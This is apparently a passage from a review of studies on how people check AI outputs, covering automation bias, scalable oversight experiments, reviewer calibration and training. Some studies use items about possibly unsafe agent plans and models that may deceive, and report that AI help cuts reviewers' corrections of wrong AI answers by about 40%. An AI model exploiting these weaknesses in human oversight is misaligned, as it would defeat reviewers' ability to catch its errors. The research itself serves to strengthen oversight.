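It is also unclear why a harsh AI mark got more deference. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. But teachers in their study rated the AI's ability below the human grader's in both the harsh and the lenient versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

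The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so choosing reviewers by age or qualifications would be premature. But the finding does give a lab reason to test people who are comfortable with AI rather than assume they will be good at checking it.

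The studies also disagree on which direction of error is easier to correct. The Greek teachers ended up closer to the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh than when it was too generous. But the teaching experts in Dong's experiment, described in the previous section, caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism. A lab that shows reviewers an AI's ratings should therefore plant errors in both directions.

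### How help can reduce corrections without reducing accuracy

AI labs hope to use AI to help people judge outputs that are too long or difficult to judge alone. Researchers call this scalable or amplified oversight. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, possibly unsafe plans for AI agents, and conversations in which a model might be deceiving someone. For each item, the researchers collected answers from three people without help, three with one kind of help and three with another, and took the most common answer in each set.

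With the first kind of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. With the second, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

People's overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with candidate answers. On the items that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with smaller questions. The table converts these results into approximate numbers of correct answers per 1,000 items.

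| Items | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653) | 498 | 545 |
| Sonnet wrong (347) | 127 | 72 |
| **All, with candidate answers** | **625** | **617** |
| Gemini right (634) | 492 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong (366) | 133 | 80 |
| **All, with smaller questions** | **625** | **645** |

People did better on the items the AI got right and worse on those it got wrong, and the two changes largely cancelled out. If a company uses the AI's answer unless a reviewer replaces it, agreeing with a right answer changes nothing, so reviewers can improve the results only by replacing wrong answers. They did this about 40% less often with either kind of help.

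People with help also replaced fewer right answers with wrong ones. For Sonnet, the number fell from 155 to 108 per 1,000. This seems to be partly because they were more reluctant to disagree with the AI. That reluctance would be an improvement if reviewers had been overruling the AI too readily, but it defeats much of the purpose of having a person catch the AI's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They used separate studies to collect judgements without help and with each kind of help. Within a dataset, nobody took part in more than one study, but the researchers have no record of random assignment, so some of the differences may come from who took part. In the dataset of possibly unsafe plans, for example, people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% or 84.9% with it. All the judgements without help in that dataset came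 from just 11 people, so a few unusually careful ones could have raised the percentage a lot.

The effect also depended on the type of question. On 300 factual search questions, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with candidate answers. This is about 79 questions, more than the net loss over the whole collection. The assistant had no web search, which may explain why its suggestions were so unhelpful there. On 120 questions about bias and fairness, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

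People also made little use of the alternatives. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying models and 16% of the time in one about emotional conversations. Choosing at random among three would have done better. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they must have been responding to the answers themselves or the reasons given for them.

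The smaller questions were meant to make people do the uncertain parts themselves, but Gemini often answered them in advance. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a smaller, earlier study, found less harm from wrong advice. It used questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second change could be due to chance. Wrong advice may have done less damage because the questions were so hard that people would have answered few correctly without it.

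Xu and colleagues also tried having an AI split tasks into smaller questions. This didn't help people detect deception, because the questions strayed from what people were supposed to judge. For a conversation about gardening, for example, they might cover the gardening advice but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later instructed their model to state the overall objective and explain why each smaller question mattered. An AI-written checklist for reviewers should include the question they have to answer.

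People's own judgement is worth keeping even when the AI is slightly more accurate. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Gemini shared more of their mistakes with each other (a correlation of 0.60) than a model shared with people (0.41). Someone who could always tell whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided people would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. No method the researchers tested came close to 78.0% on average. The potential gain depends on people making different mistakes from the AI, and help that makes them agree with it more often reduces that difference.

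### Showing evidence without a verdict

Showing reviewers what an AI found, but not its conclusion, is one way to help them without telling them what to think. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They compared several versions of its output, each shown to a different group of about 70 people.

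The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged only 60.5% of them correctly, so reviewers had many mistakes to catch.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably lower than without help |
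| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The full output helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. Selected quotations also helped when the AI was right, and they didn't reliably change accuracy when it was wrong. Search results alone made no reliable difference, so the choice of quotations seems to matter. A reviewer can check a quotation against the sentence but still has to decide whether the quotation supports it. The quotations may be accurate and useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong.

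Overall, quotations raised accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Jain and colleagues compared each of nine kinds of help with the same unaided group, so one result this strong could be due to chance. The explanation is plausible, but the effect needs replication on a different task.

The researchers also combined people with the fact-checker, using its verdict when it was confident and people's majority verdict on the other 280 sentences. The fact-checker alone judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly. The combination judged 89.3% correctly with unaided people and 91.3% with people who saw the quotations. Practice may explain part of that 2-point difference, because the unaided figure came from the first round, while some of the people who saw quotations had taken part in earlier rounds.

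Practice seems to have helped. In a later round with the same pool of people, those without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some of this rise may have come from weaker participants dropping out. Quotations no longer made a reliable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate than no help. A lab can't assume that help that works for new reviewers will still work after a few months, so it should keep testing reviewers on some items without help.

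### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A reviewer can also give their own answer before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 work by Zana Buçinca and others as evidence that such measures can reduce over-reliance on AI. They add that relying on AI can be a reasonable way to save effort. If checking is hard and the AI is usually right, a reviewer with a long queue may think accepting its answer is worth the risk.

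Radiologists may search an image differently if they see the software's marks from the start. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of software that marks possible lung nodules, notes that a radiologist who reads the image first can complete their usual systematic search. This was presumably one reason for hiding the marks at first in the MASAI trial.

But someone who has judged an item independently can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. Their reasons for changing a rating were fairly evenly spread, and included having overlooked something the AI pointed out and trusting the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason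 was greater trust in the AI, so they became surer of a rating without necessarily seeing anything new in the mammogram.

The experts in Dong's study had also scored each teaching video themselves before seeing the AI's scores, yet they caught only 44% of the planted errors. Some of their first scores may have been wrong too. Judging first doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack, so it should mainly help those who could have reached the right answer without the AI.

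It may even make some people too attached to their first answer. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this. Reviewers might make this mistake less often if they had to explain both any remaining disagreement with the AI and any change of mind.

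Recording the reviewer's first answer is useful even if it doesn't make the final one more accurate. It shows how well the reviewer does without the AI and whether they tend to abandon right answers or wrong ones. When the first answer differs from the AI's, the lab can also send the case to someone else before either answer has influenced the other.

Regular work without AI may also help reviewers keep their skills. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterward. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early warning. But reviewers who always see the AI's answer get little practice at reaching their own, and nobody would notice a loss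 of skill unless the lab tested them without the AI.

### Arguments for both answers

If an AI's explanation is too persuasive, also showing people an explanation for the opposite answer might make them think harder. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 192 people who answered difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. All of them could chat freely with an AI model, and half also read the model's arguments for both answers.

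The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, not reliably different from the model alone. The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

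This fits only partly with the other experiments. Jain's participants did no better when they saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, perhaps because they ignored both. The people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers also saw a reason for each, but they seldom picked the right answer when Sonnet preferred a different one. Seeing arguments for both sides may stop people from accepting the first explanation they read, but it doesn't help much if they can't tell which argument is sound.

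More research by reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. Everyone saw the model's answer and could check it online, and half also got questions from the model to guide their research. The guidance didn't produce a reliable improvement. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence supporting an answer they already expected to be right (confirmation bias). A lab could ask reviewers to search for evidence against the AI's answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

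An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. People who chatted with a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that people had sent fewer messages on factual questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). They suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But this strategy would explain how people with a model could do better than either alone without detecting any flaws in the model's reasoning. It works only if people know things the model doesn't and can tell when they know them.

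## Calibration: knowing how far to trust one's own judgement

A reviewer who wants to use their own answer when they know it, and the AI's when they don't, has to be able to tell the two situations apart. That depends on their calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. (Content moderators' calibration meetings are something else.)

Suppose a reviewer and an AI give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The AI is right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, and the reviewer is 95% sure, or odds of 19 to 1. If the two rely on separate evidence and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the reviewer is right are 19 to 9, a 68% chance, and the reviewer should overrule the AI. But if this reviewer's "95% sure" verdicts are right only 80% of the time, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a 31% chance, and the reviewer should accept the AI's answer.

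Calibration also determines when a reviewer looks further or refers a case to someone else. A team can tell reviewers to refer any case they are less than 80% sure of, but this rule will miss the cases where they are sure but mistaken.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose a reviewer gives ten verdicts with 80% confidence, and six are right. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability judgements, adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true:

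right verdict: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

wrong verdict: (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28

average: (6 × 0.08 + 4 × 1.28) ÷ 10 = 0.56

On this scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The reviewer would have scored 0.48 by giving the same ten verdicts at 60% confidence. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.50, which is still better than the reviewer's actual score.

Ten verdicts are too few to judge a reviewer's calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated reviewer would get six or fewer right about one time in eight.

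The Brier score also reflects resolution, which is how well the stated probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. If 5% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who gives every answer a 5% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but can't pick out a single error. That reviewer would get an excellent-looking score of 0.095, because Brier scores, like accuracy, look better when errors are rare. Comparing reviewers' scores is therefore fair only if they reviewed the same items.

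### What an hour of training did for forecasters

The best evidence that people can learn to judge probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a prime minister's resignation. The researchers randomly assigned new recruits to receive training or no training. The more effective of two courses took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.

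Trained people made better forecasts in both years, which each lasted eight to ten months. Among people who worked alone in the first year, those who took this course had an average Brier score of 0.36 in the middle weeks of a question, compared with 0.40 for those without training. Over the tournament's four years, the courses took no more than an hour, and people who forecast alone scored 6% to 12% better with training than without it. Trained forecasters could reopen the material at any time, so the results don't show how much they would have remembered without it.

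The evidence for better calibration is weaker than the evidence for better overall accuracy. The effect on calibration was of borderline statistical significance in both years (p of about 0.04 and 0.05), while the effect on resolution was clear. Even the trained forecasters remained somewhat overconfident. The worst forecasts were those made with 100% confidence. Those made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, and many people didn't revise them.

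Mellers and colleagues note that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are also well calibrated, and that all of them get clear, repeated feedback. That feedback plausibly explains their calibration, but comparing occupations can't show which feature matters. Feedback in the tournament was clear but slow, since questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough, because people who returned for another year were not reliably more accurate than newcomers.

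Reviewers of AI output get plenty of practice but little clear feedback. Someone who approves a wrong answer usually never hears about it, and for many answers nobody has settled what the right verdict was. Gold items, which have known correct answers, can provide some of this feedback if reviewers state their confidence before they see the correct answer.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

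A reviewer who sees an AI's estimate has to judge the reliability of both that estimate and their own, then combine the two estimates. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the probability of each abnormality, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes without. The researchers compared these probabilities with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

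The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' opinion. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely, and less accurate when its estimate was uncertain. The AI's estimates also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was there less accurate. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use, brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

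Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. One was giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Their best-fitting model of how radiologists combined the two sources is

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

If someone gave both sources full weight, both exponents would be 1. With an exponent of 0.26, AI evidence that should count as 9 to 1 counts as only about 1.8 to 1.

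The radiologists' other mistake was treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on 100 of the X-rays, and 60 of those patients have the disease, so a shadow alone indicates a 60% chance of disease. The AI's estimate takes account of the same shadow and of finer details.

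| AI's estimate for patients with a shadow | Patients | With the disease | Correct probability | Probability if the radiologist treats the AI as separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 98% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 85% |

The second row is the dangerous one. An estimate of 30% is well above the 10% of all patients who have the disease, so by itself it looks like evidence of disease. It multiplies the odds by about 3.9:

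(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 3.9

The radiologist's own estimate of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 3.9 gives odds of about 5.8, or a probability of 85%. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account. That is a low estimate for a patient with a shadow, so the radiologist should have gone down from 60% to 30% instead of up.

With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist's answer would be about 67%. Giving the AI too little weight therefore reduces the error from counting the shadow twice. A course that taught radiologists only to trust the AI more would make this answer less accurate.

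The researchers estimate that mistakenly treating the AI as separate evidence would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In those, seeing the AI's estimate moved them 4.2 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, where the mistake should have moved them in the right direction but not too far, they came 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, they moved 3.2 points further away, and overall the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The researchers inferred the mistake from these patterns and didn't observe anyone's reasoning, but two rival models that left it out fitted the data much worse.

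About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Yu, Moehring, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Calibration may be a better predictor. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin found that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching calibration would produce the same gains.

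### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

Amateurs made a different mistake in an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). In its first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia and were shown GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to be well calibrated. Participants could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and saw the correct answer after every statement.

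Participants were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they had or found information the AI lacked. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had copied it.

Many participants were far too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Some of these apparent errors may have been mistakes in the answer key. The researchers checked 50 statements, disagreed with the key on three and couldn't settle three more, but the key's errors seem too few to explain all the overconfidence.

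The same kind of formula gives these fact-checkers an exponent of 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's. An exponent of 1.6 means that evidence justifying 75% confidence makes them about 85% confident. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underuse of the AI's evidence would have added only 0.1.

The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This remains a guess, because the two experiments also differed in task, AI and method of estimation. People were discouragingly overconfident despite immediate feedback, but every group received feedback, so we don't know whether they would have been worse without it. Thirty statements may also be too few to learn from.

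People also made less effort when the AI was confident, so its confident mistakes get the least scrutiny. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. In the second stage, the researchers compared the same people's work with and without the AI's estimates. The quality of people's own evidence hardly changed overall. It fell mainly on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the share they would have judged correctly from their own evidence dropped by 2.7 percentage points.

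Both research teams conclude that people and AI should often divide the cases between them. For X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its estimate, unless radiologists can learn to combine that estimate properly with their own judgement. When the fact-checking team tested a similar division, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about and people deciding the rest, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. Hiding the AI's estimates on the cases left to people made almost no difference (74.7%).

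This division improves accuracy, but nobody reviews the AI's confident answers, including the wrong ones. People also have less to contribute as AI improves. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would cut the share of statements left to people from 45.5% to 13.9%. The accuracy gain over letting the AI decide everything would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

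### Too little weight, and still misled

People can give AI advice too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong, so these results need not contradict the experiments on automation bias, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance of disease and then sees AI evidence of 9 to 1 against it. If the two sources are independent and both get full weight, the probability should fall to 14%. With the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, it falls only to about 45%. That drop is much too small if the AI's evidence is sound, but it is enough to turn a "probably yes" into a "probably no", so if the AI has missed something, the radiologist now misses it too.

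The two groups of researchers also use the term "automation bias" differently. Agarwal and colleagues use it to mean giving the AI more weight than one's own evidence, averaged over all cases, while the mammogram researchers use it to mean accepting particular wrong outputs. A reviewer who shows no bias on average can still accept some wrong outputs.

Averages also hide large differences between people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% to 12% by the second year.

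That fall could mean that radiologists had learned how reliable the software was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Some of their earlier disagreement may have been wrong. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, both the radiologists and the software found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. But treatment may have cleared some of the clots by then, and doctors don't order follow-up scans for everyone.

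### Pooling reviewers by confidence

If reviewers state their confidence, a lab can give more weight to the surer one when two of them disagree. Suppose reviewer A is 90% sure that an answer is right, and B is 70% sure that it is wrong. Starting from even odds, and if they judged independently, the combined odds are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 3.9

so the answer has a 79% chance of being right. A simple vote would have been a tie.

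This works only if both reviewers are well calibrated. If A's "90% sure" verdicts are right just 65% of the time, the chance that A is right falls to about 44%, and the lab should side with B. Pooling by stated confidence gives the most influence to whoever sounds most confident, which may reward overconfidence. A lab can correct for this by replacing each stated confidence with how often that reviewer has been right on gold items at that confidence level. The lab would need many gold items per reviewer, and the record may not carry over from, say, arithmetic to medical advice.

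Mellers and colleagues report that their best method of combining forecasts gave some people more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because together they know more than any one of them does. It would be a mistake if two reviewers had both trusted the same fluent but false paragraph, because it would count one piece of evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

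Pooling people with an AI may not add much either. In the fact-checking experiment, a statistical model that combined each person's stated probability with the AI's estimate was right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases between people and the AI. The participants had no reason to exaggerate, but reviewers who learn that confident verdicts count for more might overstate their confidence to win disagreements, unless the lab also scores their stated confidence. The Brier score suits this because people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

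## Short courses and warnings: what randomised trials found

The forecasters' training took about 45 minutes and improved their forecasts for most of a year. A similarly short course for people who check AI output could tell them that the AI makes mistakes, show them what the mistakes look like, or teach them a procedure for finding them. The trials only partly support the idea that teaching a procedure works best. That idea seems promising because someone who has only heard that an AI is sometimes wrong still has to work out what to do about it.

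### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments on an invented medical task. Participants judged whether patients had a disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. The answer depended only on which colour was more common. Each of the first 60 pictures came with a label, "positive" or "negative", supposedly from an AI. Ten of the labels were wrong, all on pictures with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

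In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third also had a group who read the warning but got no help from the AI. The table covers only pictures with the colour mix that the AI got wrong.

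| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI's recommendations. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not reliably differ, so the wording may not matter.

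The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment but almost none in the third while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Even the warned participants made far more errors than people who had never seen the AI's labels.

The evidence that warnings reduce errors after the AI is removed is somewhat better, although the researchers' argument for it is weak. In the third experiment, the unwarned group did worse than people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not reliably differ from them. This doesn't show that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other, and the direct comparison between them was not significant. However, pooling the second and third experiments gives error rates after the AI was removed of about 14% with a warning and 26% without, and by a rough calculation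 that gap is too large to be chance. Each session took under 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last until the next day.

Most participants noticed without a warning that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and the group's average estimate of the AI's error rate was 19%, close to the true 17%. They still copied about a third of its wrong labels. In the first experiment, the uninformed group copied more of the wrong labels as the task went on, while the "20% wrong" group stayed cautious. A warning may work by keeping people checking rather than by giving them new information.

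The warnings didn't make people reject noticeably more of the AI's correct labels, probably because anyone who compared the two colours could see whether a label was right.

A lesson about ChatGPT had a worse result on a harder task. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One, which took about four minutes to read, explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other was a general introduction. The students then got eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

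| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 44% | 51% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 19% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Only the increase in false alarms was statistically significant. The lower c means that students who read the lesson were more willing to reject answers. Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because that would also have made students accept fewer wrong answers. But students did accept slightly fewer, and the study was too small to rule out a much bigger drop.

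The lesson may have made the students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as changing their criterion. If they had kept the same d′ and only become readier to reject answers, a false alarm rate of 37% should have come with a catch rate of about 65%, not 51%. With 36 students, however, this shortfall could also be due to chance.

Students probably rejected many of ChatGPT's wrong answers without detecting a mistake, and often seem to have been unable to solve the puzzle. After rejecting an answer, they had to choose from four others. When the rejected answer was wrong, they chose the right one only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

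This would be a poor tradeoff in work where errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and these rates carried over, reviewers who took the lesson would catch about four more errors but reject about 168 more correct answers.

Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong AI advice and to reject correct advice. A shift in criterion alone can't produce both effects. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, who warned people that a model became less accurate on unfamiliar data. This told people where to expect errors, which is more useful than a general reminder. The Estonian study had too few students to outweigh these trials, but it shows why a trial of AI literacy should include correct AI answers.

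### Letting people experience a failure

People may take a warning about an automated aid more seriously once they have seen it fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the assistant could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the assistant also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. An experimenter gave feedback on how well they had detected faults.

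In the test that followed, the assistant reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The experienced group had been checking the system more often when no alarm was sounding. When the assistant later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice), but by then everyone had experienced a failure. Each group had only about ten people, but the first difference is large enough to be convincing.

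The benefit didn't extend to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the assistant reported a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants experienced wrong diagnoses in training instead. They afterwards checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Similarly, students who searched for planted Ts and Os got better only at finding the letters they had been shown.

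Experiencing missed alarms in training clearly helped people notice the next one. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This conclusion is too strong if it means that they can't reduce any of the errors the term covers. But a trainer who wants people to catch both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses would probably have to include examples of both in the training.

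The evidence on newer AI systems is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less. But seeing early failures didn't help the crowdworkers who checked greenhouse gas figures. This may be because the crowdworkers, unlike the engineering students, got no feedback on those failures, although the two tasks also differed in most other ways.

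### Teaching a way to check

The largest randomised test of whether a course can help people find planted errors used journal reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited people who review for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Their later analysis of the trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), gives the number randomised as 607. One group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial critically. Another got the same material as a package to study at home, and a control group got neither.

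Every reviewer was asked to assess three papers, each with nine major planted errors. The first came before the training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months after that.

| Major errors found, out of nine | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home study | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found roughly one more error than the control group, but still missed about six. Home study worked at least as well as the workshop and would be much cheaper. On the third paper, trained reviewers still found more errors, but the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed mainly because the control group did better than before.

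Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Those figures closely match the results for the third paper in the *BMJ* trial, so they probably come from that trial. Cochrane concludes, with low certainty, that training may slightly improve error detection. It also found that emailing reviewers reminders to use a checklist made little or no difference.

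The *BMJ* training may also have lowered the reviewers' threshold for rejecting a paper. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was the right decision for papers this bad, but Schroter and colleagues didn't include any sound papers, so we can't tell whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good ones. The trained reviewers did name more of the planted errors, which is harder to explain by general harshness.

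Lateral reading is a much simpler procedure in which the reader leaves an unfamiliar website and searches for what other sources say about whoever is behind it. The idea came from research on professional fact-checkers, who did this routinely. Historians and students tended to stay on the page, and dubious websites fooled them far more often.

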